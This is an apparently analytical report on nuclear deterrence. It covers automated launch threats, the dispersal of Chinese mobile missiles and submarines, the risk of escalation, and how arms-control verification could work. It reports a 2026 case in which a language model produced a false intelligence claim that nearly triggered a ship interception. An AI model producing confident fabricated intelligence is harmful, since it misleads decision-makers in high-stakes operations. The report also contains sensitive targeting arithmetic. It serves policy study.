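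Three experiments in Britain tested the idea. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirm that the AI system is on.

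The first experiment, in 2023, had 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary threat, and thought an accidental launch about 13 points more likely. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary threat. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statements about who would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

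In the third experiment, 117 members of Parliament read both versions. Their support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases and did not think accidents were more likely with automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for the automated system, or may have thought it gave them a better excuse for backing down.

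The results are evidence that automation can make a nuclear threat more effective, but the MPs' answers cast doubt on the theory that it does so by making the threat more believable. The scenario also differs greatly from North Korea's position. Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons and was using the threat to protect an invasion, while North Korea would mainly want to deter an attack on a small force that might not survive it.

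North Korea would also have to persuade its enemies that it had really switched such a system on. The participants learned this from their own side's intelligence services. A public demonstration might help, but it could also show American and South Korean specialists how the system communicates and where to attack it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which many players who could hack an enemy's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that advantage went on to launch a nuclear attack.

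## Would dispersing forces help, and what would it do in a crisis?

Dispersal would help a weaker nuclear power, because an attacker would have to search for scattered launchers instead of hitting a few garrisons. Unlike launch on warning, it protects missiles without requiring leaders to fire them in a hurry. But launchers leave their bases in much the same way whether a government wants to protect or use them, so a frightened rival may strike before the move is complete.

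### From 24 warheads to 1,800

China keeps its mobile intercontinental missiles with about a dozen brigades, judging by the bases that Kristensen and colleagues list. While the launchers are at their bases, an attacker would need only about 24 warheads to aim two at each base.

Dispersal helps more the longer forces have been out of garrison. By the earlier estimate, covering every road a brigade could have reached would take about nine warheads after 15 minutes and about 150 after an hour. For a dozen brigades, the total rises from 24 warheads before they leave garrison to 108 after 15 minutes and 1,800 after an hour, which is roughly the number the United States has deployed.

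These figures apply only if the attacker loses track of the launchers as they leave. If it could follow most of them, it would need far fewer weapons. CSIS expects China's mobile missiles to remain very vulnerable in peacetime unless the Rocket Force changes how it disperses them.

Dispersal also has drawbacks. Moving-target radar can detect a launcher on the road but not one in a garage. Warheads have to leave storage, which exposes them to accidents, theft and attack. Crews in garrison can take orders by cable, but scattered crews need radios or couriers. If 100 crews each reported by radio four times a day, they would make 12,000 transmissions a month that an enemy could intercept.

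Commanders also have less control over a crew hidden in a distant valley than over one in barracks. A cautious government could send out the launchers and keep the warheads in storage. But the crews would have to meet warhead convoys later, perhaps under attack, and each meeting would give the enemy another chance to find them.

### Constant patrols or dispersal on warning

A state can keep some launchers in the field all the time, or keep them all in garrison until it expects an attack. The table compares these choices for a hypothetical force of 24 launchers. It assumes that each launcher has a 5 per cent chance of surviving an attack in garrison and a 40 per cent chance in the field, and that each one's survival is independent of the others'.

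| Position when the attack arrives | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 in garrison | 1.2 | 29% |
| Eight on patrol, 16 in garrison | 4.0 | 0.7% |
| All 24 dispersed after a warning | 9.6 | Less than 0.001% |

Dispersing on warning saves the most launchers if the warning comes and leaders act on it. If they miss the warning, the attacker has a 29 per cent chance of destroying every launcher. Keeping a third of the force on patrol cuts that chance to less than 1 per cent, even in a surprise attack.

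Constant patrols have another advantage in a crisis, because the rival sees nothing new. But they require warheads on the road every day of the year, which China's leaders have been unwilling to accept. They also give an enemy more to study. Eight launchers would spend a combined 2,920 days a year in the field, and software could search the enemy's records of those patrols for the crews' habits.

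### China's submarines

Missile submarines can stay dispersed for months. China has six Type 094 submarines with 12 missiles each, based at Longpo on the southern island of Hainan. The Pentagon says China began "near-continuous" patrols in 2021. In satellite images from 8 March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues found four of the submarines at Longpo and the other two at a shipyard in the north-east, so CSIS's claim that one is always at sea is too strong. An attacker could have struck the whole sea-based force at two places that day.

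One submarine at sea is also a fragile deterrent, because sinking it destroys all 12 of its missiles. If the United States had a 60 per cent chance of trailing any given Chinese submarine, it would have the same chance of being able to sink the only one on patrol. If four were on patrol and the chances of trailing each were independent, the chance of trailing them all would be about 13 per cent.

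Wu concluded in 2011 that China urgently needed to make its noisy Type 094 submarines quieter. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first boats were two orders of magnitude louder than the quietest American and Russian ones. If that means 100 times the sound power, an enemy could hear them from about ten times as far away, because sound spreading in all directions weakens with the square of the distance. An enemy could therefore hear them across about 100 times the area. These figures are rough because seawater bends and absorbs sound.

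The two newest boats are probably quieter, and China is building more of that type. But Kristensen and colleagues still consider the class noisy and expect China to keep it in protected waters during a war. Wu's 2011 judgement therefore holds for the older boats, and probably to a lesser degree for the newer ones.

Keeping the submarines in protected waters limits what they can hit. The older JL-2 missile has a range of about 7,200 kilometres, enough to reach Guam, Hawaii and Alaska from near China. The newer JL-3 can fly about 10,000 kilometres. It could reach the north-western part of the continental United States from the Bohai Sea, in the north, but could not reach any of it from the South China Sea. To hit Washington, DC, a submarine would have to sail past north-eastern Japan.

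China's main submarine base, on Hainan, is therefore at the wrong end of its coast for striking America. To reach the Bohai, a submarine would have to sail past Taiwan, where the war might already have begun. Since May 2025 a Type 094 has docked periodically at Jianggezhuang, a northern base where apparently no Type 094 had docked for almost a decade. China may want to operate more submarines from the north, but Kristensen and colleagues don't know why the boat is there.

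The United States and its allies use ships, patrol aircraft and underwater sensors in narrow passages to look for Chinese submarines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China submarine missile test reveals progress and persistent nuclear challenges*. In the South China Sea, Chinese warships and aircraft usually escort the submarines. The escorts can drive off pursuers, but they also reveal roughly where the submarines are.

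Submarines also make political control harder. Most radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a crew has to bring an antenna near the surface or rely on very slow signals. Talmadge (2019) argues in *China and Nuclear Weapons* that a robust submarine deterrent would probably require the Chinese Communist Party to loosen its centralized control, because a commander at sea must be able to launch.

### The July 2026 test and the Type 096

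On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. Xinhua called the launch routine annual training (*Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine*, 2026). Kristensen and colleagues think the missile was a JL-2 flying its full range for the first time. A Chinese military expert thought it was the missile China had paraded in September 2025, with a probable range of more than 8,000 kilometres (quoted in Guo and Liang, *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine*, 2026).

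Wang (2026), in *What does China's submarine missile test mean for its nuclear triad expansion?*, calls the launch China's first known test of a submarine-launched ballistic missile since 1982. That is probably wrong, since Kristensen and colleagues list a reported JL-3 test in 2018 and at least two more since. Tong Zhao told Wang that the launch was the first public demonstration of the capability, and that China probably intended it more as a signal than as a technical experiment.

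The test let China's leaders check how well they could command a submarine at sea. It did not test whether the submarine could hide in wartime, because China had told several governments about the launch in advance. A JL-2 test would also show little about how far the submarines can now strike if China has already replaced that missile with the JL-3, as the Pentagon reportedly estimates.

China plans a quieter submarine, the Type 096. Construction was supposed to start in the early 2020s, but in 2024 the Pentagon still expected it to begin "soon". Kristensen and colleagues expect each boat to carry 12 to 16 missiles, and the Pentagon expects those missiles to outrange the JL-3. The longer range may matter more than the quieter machinery if it lets crews threaten American cities without leaving protected waters.

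With both classes in service, China could eventually have eight to ten missile submarines. Britain runs four to keep one always on patrol. At that ratio, China could keep two or three at sea with a fleet of ten.

### Protection or preparation?

In 2013 Wu observed that Chinese scholars generally stressed the stabilising effect of forces that could survive an attack, while most Western scholars worried about escalation in a crisis. Both can be right about dispersal, because a dispersed force gives a rival less reason to strike, but the rival may be most tempted to strike while the force is dispersing.

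Other governments can believe China's no-first-use pledge partly because China keeps its warheads in storage. Talmadge notes that this practice and China's small arsenal have made a disarming surprise attack by China virtually impossible. When China moves warheads out of storage and launchers out of garrison, other governments lose that reassurance, even if China's leaders only want to protect their weapons.

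Dispersal is weaker evidence that China is preparing to attack if a rival thinks China would often disperse for defensive reasons. Suppose American leaders see a 2 per cent chance that China is preparing to attack, and are sure that its launchers would leave garrison if it were. If they think China would also disperse 90 per cent of the time when it only feared being attacked, seeing the launchers leave should raise their estimate to only 2.2 per cent. If they think it would do so 20 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to about 9 per cent. Regular exercises and patrols would make defensive dispersal look more normal, though they could also hide real preparations for an attack.

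False intelligence could make this worse. In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a large language model to produce an intelligence report containing the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. The US military made plans to intercept the ship, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Officials discovered the error shortly before the operation, according to Mehta (2026) in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

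The incident concerned a ship's cargo, not a nuclear alert, and Biddle's title overstates how close it came to causing a war. But an AI-written error evidently reached the people planning an operation before anyone caught it. With launchers already on the road, a false report that warheads had left China's central depot could be far more dangerous than this one.

### Forty warheads or two

Suppose leaders of the stronger state think there is a 50 per cent chance that the weaker one will attack them with 40 warheads. If they wait, they expect an average of 20 warheads to hit their country. If they strike first, they expect two to survive and hit it. By this measure, striking first is better whenever they put the chance of attack above 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of 40 is two.

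Dispersal raises the threshold for striking first, which is how likely an attack must be before striking first looks better than waiting. If 15 warheads would survive a first strike, the threshold is 37.5 per cent, and if 30 would survive, it is 75 per cent. But a leader who can strike now and face two warheads, or wait a few hours and face 15, may feel pressed to decide before the launchers disperse.

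The comparison between 20 and two ignores that the leaders cannot measure the 50 per cent, and that talks might reduce it if they waited. The estimate of two could also be wrong. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has deceived their sensors and 30 warheads would survive, the average number surviving a first strike rises to 4.8.

The average number of surviving warheads also doesn't show how likely it is that none survive. If each of the 40 warheads independently has a 5 per cent chance of surviving, two survive on average, but there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one does. A leader who strikes first therefore has only a 13 per cent chance of suffering no nuclear attack, compared with 50 per cent for a leader who waits. Striking first is the better choice for a leader who judges by the average number of warheads, but not for one who sees the loss of any city as intolerable.

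### Why firing first is different for the weaker side

Firing first would do little to protect a weaker state, despite the common claim that a vulnerable state must "use or lose" its nuclear weapons. The weaker state cannot disarm the stronger one. If each of China's 40 warheads in this example somehow destroyed ten American ones, the United States would still have about 1,400 deployed. China would have turned a possible American attack into an almost certain one, probably on its cities as well as its missiles.

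Losing the missiles may well be less disastrous than firing them first. Even leaders who were sure that an American strike was coming might do better to hide what they could, keep trying to stop the war and retaliate with whatever survived. This argument is weaker for North Korea, whose leaders may expect to die in a conventional war and so have less to lose by firing first.

Fear is more likely to push a weaker state into steps short of a full attack. The state may arm its launchers and send them out, prepare to launch on warning, or give officers authority to fire. Each of these steps raises the risk of a mistaken or unauthorised launch.

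The state might also use one or two nuclear weapons, perhaps against a ship or a base, to frighten the enemy into stopping. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule. Limited use would keep most of the force in reserve, but it could convince the stronger side that the rest was about to follow. Talmadge is therefore right that fear of a disarming strike could create rational pressures to use nuclear weapons early, though the case for using one or two weapons early is much stronger than the case for using the whole force.

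### Schelling and the fear of being attacked first

The economist Thomas Schelling described how two sides that both want peace might still go to war, simply because one fears that the other is about to attack out of the same fear. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he examined whether these fears could compound through a "multiplier" effect, even between rational players who understood their predicament.

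A simple calculation shows how such a multiplier could work, though it is not Schelling's own model. Each side starts with a 2 per cent chance of attacking for reasons other than fear of being attacked. Its chance then rises by 0.8 percentage points for every percentage point in the chance it expects the other side to attack. The first round of fear raises the chance from 2 to 3.6 per cent, the next raises it to about 4.9, and it eventually settles at 10 per cent. If each point added only 0.5, it would settle at 4 per cent.

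The spiral is weaker when one side has little to gain from firing first. If the stronger side's chance of firing first still rises by 0.8 points for each point of fear, but the weaker side's rises by only 0.2, the chances settle at about 4.3 and 2.9 per cent respectively. The spiral strengthens again if the weaker side responds with alerts that the stronger side mistakes for preparations to attack.

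Survivable forces dampen the spiral because leaders can wait before acting. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights began to flash. Dispersal can provide such a force once the launchers are hidden, but the state first has to get through the period when they are moving.

### Hitting nuclear forces by accident

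A conventional war could endanger nuclear weapons even if neither side meant to attack them. Talmadge quotes a Pentagon warning that nuclear units would become harder to tell from conventional ones once China sent its mobile missiles to hiding places.

If 100 of the roughly 300 DF-26 launchers were nuclear, and American pilots could not tell them from the others, ten successful strikes would have about a 98 per cent chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher. If intelligence let the pilots avoid 90 per cent of the nuclear launchers, the chance would still be about 39 per cent.

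Losing one nuclear launcher would hardly affect China's ability to retaliate. The danger is that Chinese leaders might take several such losses as the start of a campaign to disarm China with conventional weapons. They would have to judge this from late and incomplete field reports.

Submarines create the same problem. China bases attack submarines at Longpo alongside its missile submarines, so an American raid on the port could hit both. At sea, an American crew defending a convoy might mistake a missile submarine for an attack submarine and sink it.

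Attacks on radars and communications could be just as alarming. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, warns that vulnerable command systems raise the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war. In Talmadge's Cold War example, American aircraft might have bombed Soviet radars to get past air defences, which would also have weakened the Soviet Union's warning of a nuclear attack.

Wu is much less worried than Talmadge. In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2021), Wu examined three ways a major conventional war could become nuclear: use-it-or-lose-it pressure, unauthorised or accidental launch, and attempts at damage limitation. Wu judged the risk of escalation by any of them to be "extremely low". However, at a seminar described in the Belfer Center's *Sino-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, Wu named three causes of such escalation: the vulnerability of China's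 nuclear forces, its unplanned mixing of nuclear and conventional weapons, and the confusion of war. Open Nuclear Network's *US-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* also considers nuclear conflict unlikely, but finds that the pressures would be sharpest in a crisis over Taiwan.

Wu's reassurance depends on both sides planning carefully and holding back during a war. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would have strong military reasons to attack DF-26 launchers that threatened Guam and submarines that threatened their ships. Sparing the nuclear-armed launchers and submarines could mean leaving some conventionally armed ones free to fire.

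## Can restraint or agreement replace concealment?

An agreement could make a hidden force safer, but it probably won't replace hiding any time soon. The steps governments can most easily accept, such as giving notice of missile tests, do little to protect launchers. Limits on the satellites that track launchers would help more, but the United States has little reason to accept them while it is ahead. A weaker state can rarely let inspectors check its compliance without showing them something useful to an attacker.

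### How an inspection can help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring good enough to catch cheating can also give the monitoring state a large military advantage. If every inspection that would catch cheating also gives that advantage, the two sides can't make a deal, even one that would leave both better off.

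In their model, a state that secretly tries to arm may succeed, in which case its rival soon finds out. If it fails, the rival may still detect the attempt. Suppose the state gives up 1 unit to make an attempt, which has a 10 per cent chance of success, and success is worth 50 units. Cheating is then worth 4 units on average, before counting the risk of exposure. If the state would lose the deal's benefits, worth 10 units, when exposed, the chance of exposure has to be at least 40 per cent to deter cheating. Successful attempts are always exposed and make up 10 percentage points of that, so monitors have to detect at least a third of the failed attempts (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4).

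Even a simple count could stop a hidden force from meeting the second requirement. In the earlier example of 100 launchers, the possibility of an undiscovered tunnel complex cut the attacker's chance of complete success from 90 to 72 per cent. An inspection that ruled out the complex would raise it back to 90 per cent without revealing any launcher's location.

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three historical cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had banned weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor with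 its own intelligence.

These cases support the theory, but Coe and Vaynman may be too quick to deny that the desire for superiority is an obstacle to agreement. They argue that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply, through a deal. Such a deal seems unlikely here, because it is hard to imagine what Washington could offer China in return for giving up its deterrent.

### What China won't disclose

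China's refusal to publish exact numbers and sites fits this argument. In a chapter of Li and Zhao's book, Wu adds the precise range, accuracy, trajectory and guidance of Chinese missiles to the list of facts that would help an enemy. China's official position is that transparency must not reduce any country's security. In 1993, a Chinese delegate told an international meeting of parliamentarians that the states with the largest and most advanced arsenals should disclose first.

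Most of the Chinese scholars Wu surveys think openness about intentions matters more than openness about capabilities. They point out that Washington doesn't worry about Britain's nuclear weapons because it doesn't fear Britain. Western scholars reply that a government can change its intentions much faster than its forces. A military planner would have to side with the Western scholars, but there is evidence that trust can make China more open. In the 1980s and 1990s, China let American visitors into almost all of its nuclear weapons research facilities, knowing that some were intelligence officers. The exchanges stopped after a US congressional report accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs.

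It is also safer for a state to show visitors a laboratory than a hiding place. The American visitors learned a good deal about China's warheads, but a laboratory tour would not have revealed where China would send its launchers in a crisis.

Some Chinese secrecy protects nothing. Wu's example is the missile force's headquarters, which did not appear on any map even though foreign leaders had visited it. Wu attributes China's secrecy to habit and a closed political culture as well as military need. China could therefore disclose more without much risk, but the rough totals it could safely publish would not let anyone check whether it was obeying a limit on launchers.

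### If the rival can already see

A rival that can count launchers from orbit doesn't need inspectors to verify a limit on them, so the two sides could make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, in which each relies on its own intelligence. China's 320 desert silos are an obvious candidate. The United States already knows where the silos at Yumen are, but an inspector there might learn which ones hold missiles. China could therefore accept a limit on silos more easily than a limit on loaded silos.

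Mobile launchers lose the most protection when they give up the last of their concealment. If an attacker's chance of locating each of 20 launchers rises from 50 to 60 per cent, its chance of locating them all stays below 0.01 per cent. If the chance for each rises from 90 to 95 per cent, the chance of locating them all rises from 12 to 36 per cent. A state that has lost most of its concealment may therefore have more to fear from an inspection than one that is still well hidden. This obstacle to an agreement disappears only when the state has nothing left to hide, and by then its rival may see no need to bargain.

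China also doesn't know how much the United States can see. To convince China that inspections would reveal nothing new, the United States would have to disclose what its sensors had found, and China could then move the launchers. AI doesn't remove the trade-off, because software that counts launchers for a treaty could also find them for a strike. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a talk by Vaynman, makes the general point that information used for monitoring can also reveal targets.

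### The case for American restraint

The stronger side could instead hold back on its own, without asking for inspections. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), Glaser and Fetter argue that the United States should stop trying to preserve its ability to limit the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can devastate the other even after being attacked.

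They think damage limitation would add little to American security. One American warhead over a Chinese city would kill about a million people, and a single submarine's warheads could kill more than 80 million, so China already has ample reason not to attack. They also expected American and allied conventional forces to be able to defend Japan. They weigh these small benefits against the danger of pushing China towards launch on warning or delegated launch authority. The United States would also have a reason to strike before China's launchers dispersed, and its efforts would reinforce Beijing's belief that the United States was hostile.

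Glaser and Fetter also set out the case for keeping the capability. It could save lives in a nuclear war, help deter attacks on the United States and make American promises to defend allies more believable. It might also reassure allies that could otherwise build their own nuclear weapons. The argument about saving lives is the hardest to answer, because deterrence cannot protect anyone once it has failed. On allies, they reply that the United States kept its commitment to Western Europe credible during the Cold War without being able to limit damage from a Soviet attack.

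Taiwan is a harder case for them because China is more likely to win a conventional war there than against Japan. They still advise restraint because they think Taiwan matters much more to China than to the United States. An American leader who considered Taiwan vital could reasonably disagree.

Glaser and Fetter counted about 45 Chinese missiles able to reach American cities and cited a forecast of slightly more than 100 by 2030, but the Pentagon now credits China with 400 intercontinental missiles. The larger force makes damage limitation harder. But Glaser and Fetter accepted that the long-term contest would depend partly on whether the United States could reliably find mobile launchers, and the Space Force is now trying to build satellites that could help find them. If those satellites work, they will make damage limitation more feasible but also increase the crisis pressures that worried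 Glaser and Fetter.

On their account, the United States would have to do more than declare that it accepts mutual vulnerability. It would have to forgo real-time tracking of China's mobile missiles, defences designed to stop China's intercontinental missiles, and large numbers of fast conventional missiles that could strike China's nuclear forces. It could keep its nuclear arsenal, including the warheads that can destroy silos. American policy is moving in the opposite direction. In addition to the plans for tracking satellites, President Trump announced a major expansion of missile defence, the Golden Dome, in January 2025, according to Perry World House.

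### Which limits could anyone check?

Traditional treaties limit warheads, but Li and Wu argue that American damage limitation against China depends more on intelligence than on warhead numbers. They think halving either country's arsenal would not change much. This is a fair judgement about mobile launchers but less convincing for silos, because attacking silos can use up hundreds of American warheads.

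The table compares some possible measures.

| Measure | Could the other side check it? | Who would probably object? | Would it help China's missiles survive or get through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit tracking satellites | Their number, but not their use | United States | Yes |
| Limit interceptors | Fairly well on the ground, less well in orbit | United States | Yes |
| Don't target nuclear forces with AI | No | United States | Only if it kept the pledge |
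| Stop making fissile material for weapons | Fairly well, at reactors and enrichment plants | China | No |
| Give notice of missile launches | Yes | Few states | No |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear use | No | Perhaps North Korea | No |

Satellites are hard to limit because a radar that can follow a missile launcher can also follow a tank. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma of states that want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. A cap on radar satellites would also affect companies that sell images, and new software could make the permitted satellites better at tracking.

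Limits on interceptors are more promising, at least for those based on the ground, because satellites can count their silos. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* suggests that Washington could test China's willingness by offering talks on trade-offs involving interceptors. But a cap on numbers would not be enough, because the United States has mostly improved the quality of its defences. Li and Wu point out that an American radar in South Korea can observe the backs of Chinese warheads heading for the United States, which makes it easier to distinguish them from decoys that resemble warheads only from the front.

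A future agreement could also limit where the United States puts interceptors, and China could check their locations from orbit. Some American scientists proposed interceptors that would hit missiles while their engines were still burning. Li and Wu say these might work against a small country such as North Korea but not against one as large as China. The United States instead chose a system that could threaten both countries' missiles.

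A pledge not to use AI against nuclear forces would be almost impossible to check. A program that finds trucks in satellite images can find missile launchers too, and neither government would show the other its target lists.

Halting the production of fissile material for weapons comes closest to avoiding Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Inspectors at a reactor would learn nothing about launchers hidden in the mountains. Their findings could help outsiders estimate the maximum size of China's arsenal, but Wu thinks China can safely reveal a rough ceiling. The drawback for China is that a halt would limit its build-up, which may soon need new plutonium.

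Launch notices are much easier because warning satellites would detect an unannounced test anyway. China told several governments before it launched a missile from a submarine in July 2026. Notices can prevent a test from being mistaken for an attack, but they don't make launchers harder to find.

Human control over nuclear use also has wide support in principle. Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed it in 2024, though Perry World House says governments have not yet formally committed to renouncing AI launch decisions. Such a commitment would still allow AI to find launchers that a human then decides to attack.

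### Diplomacy in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Trump rejected Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document.

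The United States and China last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. American officials have since described quiet talks in 2026 about China's arsenal and about an American allegation that it conducted a small nuclear test in 2020. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that Washington was pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. CNN reported that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association (*Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026).

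Unofficial contacts also continue. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear dangers, says former American officials met Chinese experts in Beijing on 9 and 10 November to discuss how to prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, including new risks from AI.

Ten days later Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. Their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published by Xinhua, promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

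Xi may have become slightly more flexible. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but Xi's published statement left out that condition, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The omission is weak evidence of a new policy, and Trump's account suggests that China still wants deep American cuts. He told Fox News that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. Such a cut would still leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times China's total. By Li and Wu's reasoning, it would also protect China's hidden launchers less than a limit on American sensors would.

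The Arms Control Association wants the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to freeze the size of their forces. Satellites could verify much of a freeze on silos, but China would have to accept a stockpile roughly a sixth the size of America's, and the freeze would not make its launchers any harder to find.

### Why would a leader trade its advantage away?

A country that leads in sensing has good reasons to keep its lead. Satellites that could find hidden nuclear forces could also find tanks and air defences in a conventional war over Taiwan. By accepting limits, the United States would also give up an advantage China can't yet match, in return for promises that may be hard to check. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and the same doubt applies to the United States.

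The best reason for the United States to negotiate limits on its sensors is that its lead may not last. It could get more in return before China learned to defeat them than afterwards. Restraint might also leave the United States better off if China would respond to better tracking by building more missiles and keeping its force ready to launch on warning. One possible bargain would combine limits on American interceptors with a halt to Chinese plutonium production for weapons. China could count the interceptors on the ground, and inspectors could monitor the reactors without going near a missile launcher.

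A president would not have to believe in mutual vulnerability to accept such a bargain. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage together when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Agreements don't require friendly relations either, as War on the Rocks points out. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, the uncertainty that follows new leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

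China would probably keep hiding its launchers even after an agreement, because the United States could withdraw, as it did in 2002 from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Radar satellites built for other purposes would also still pass overhead.
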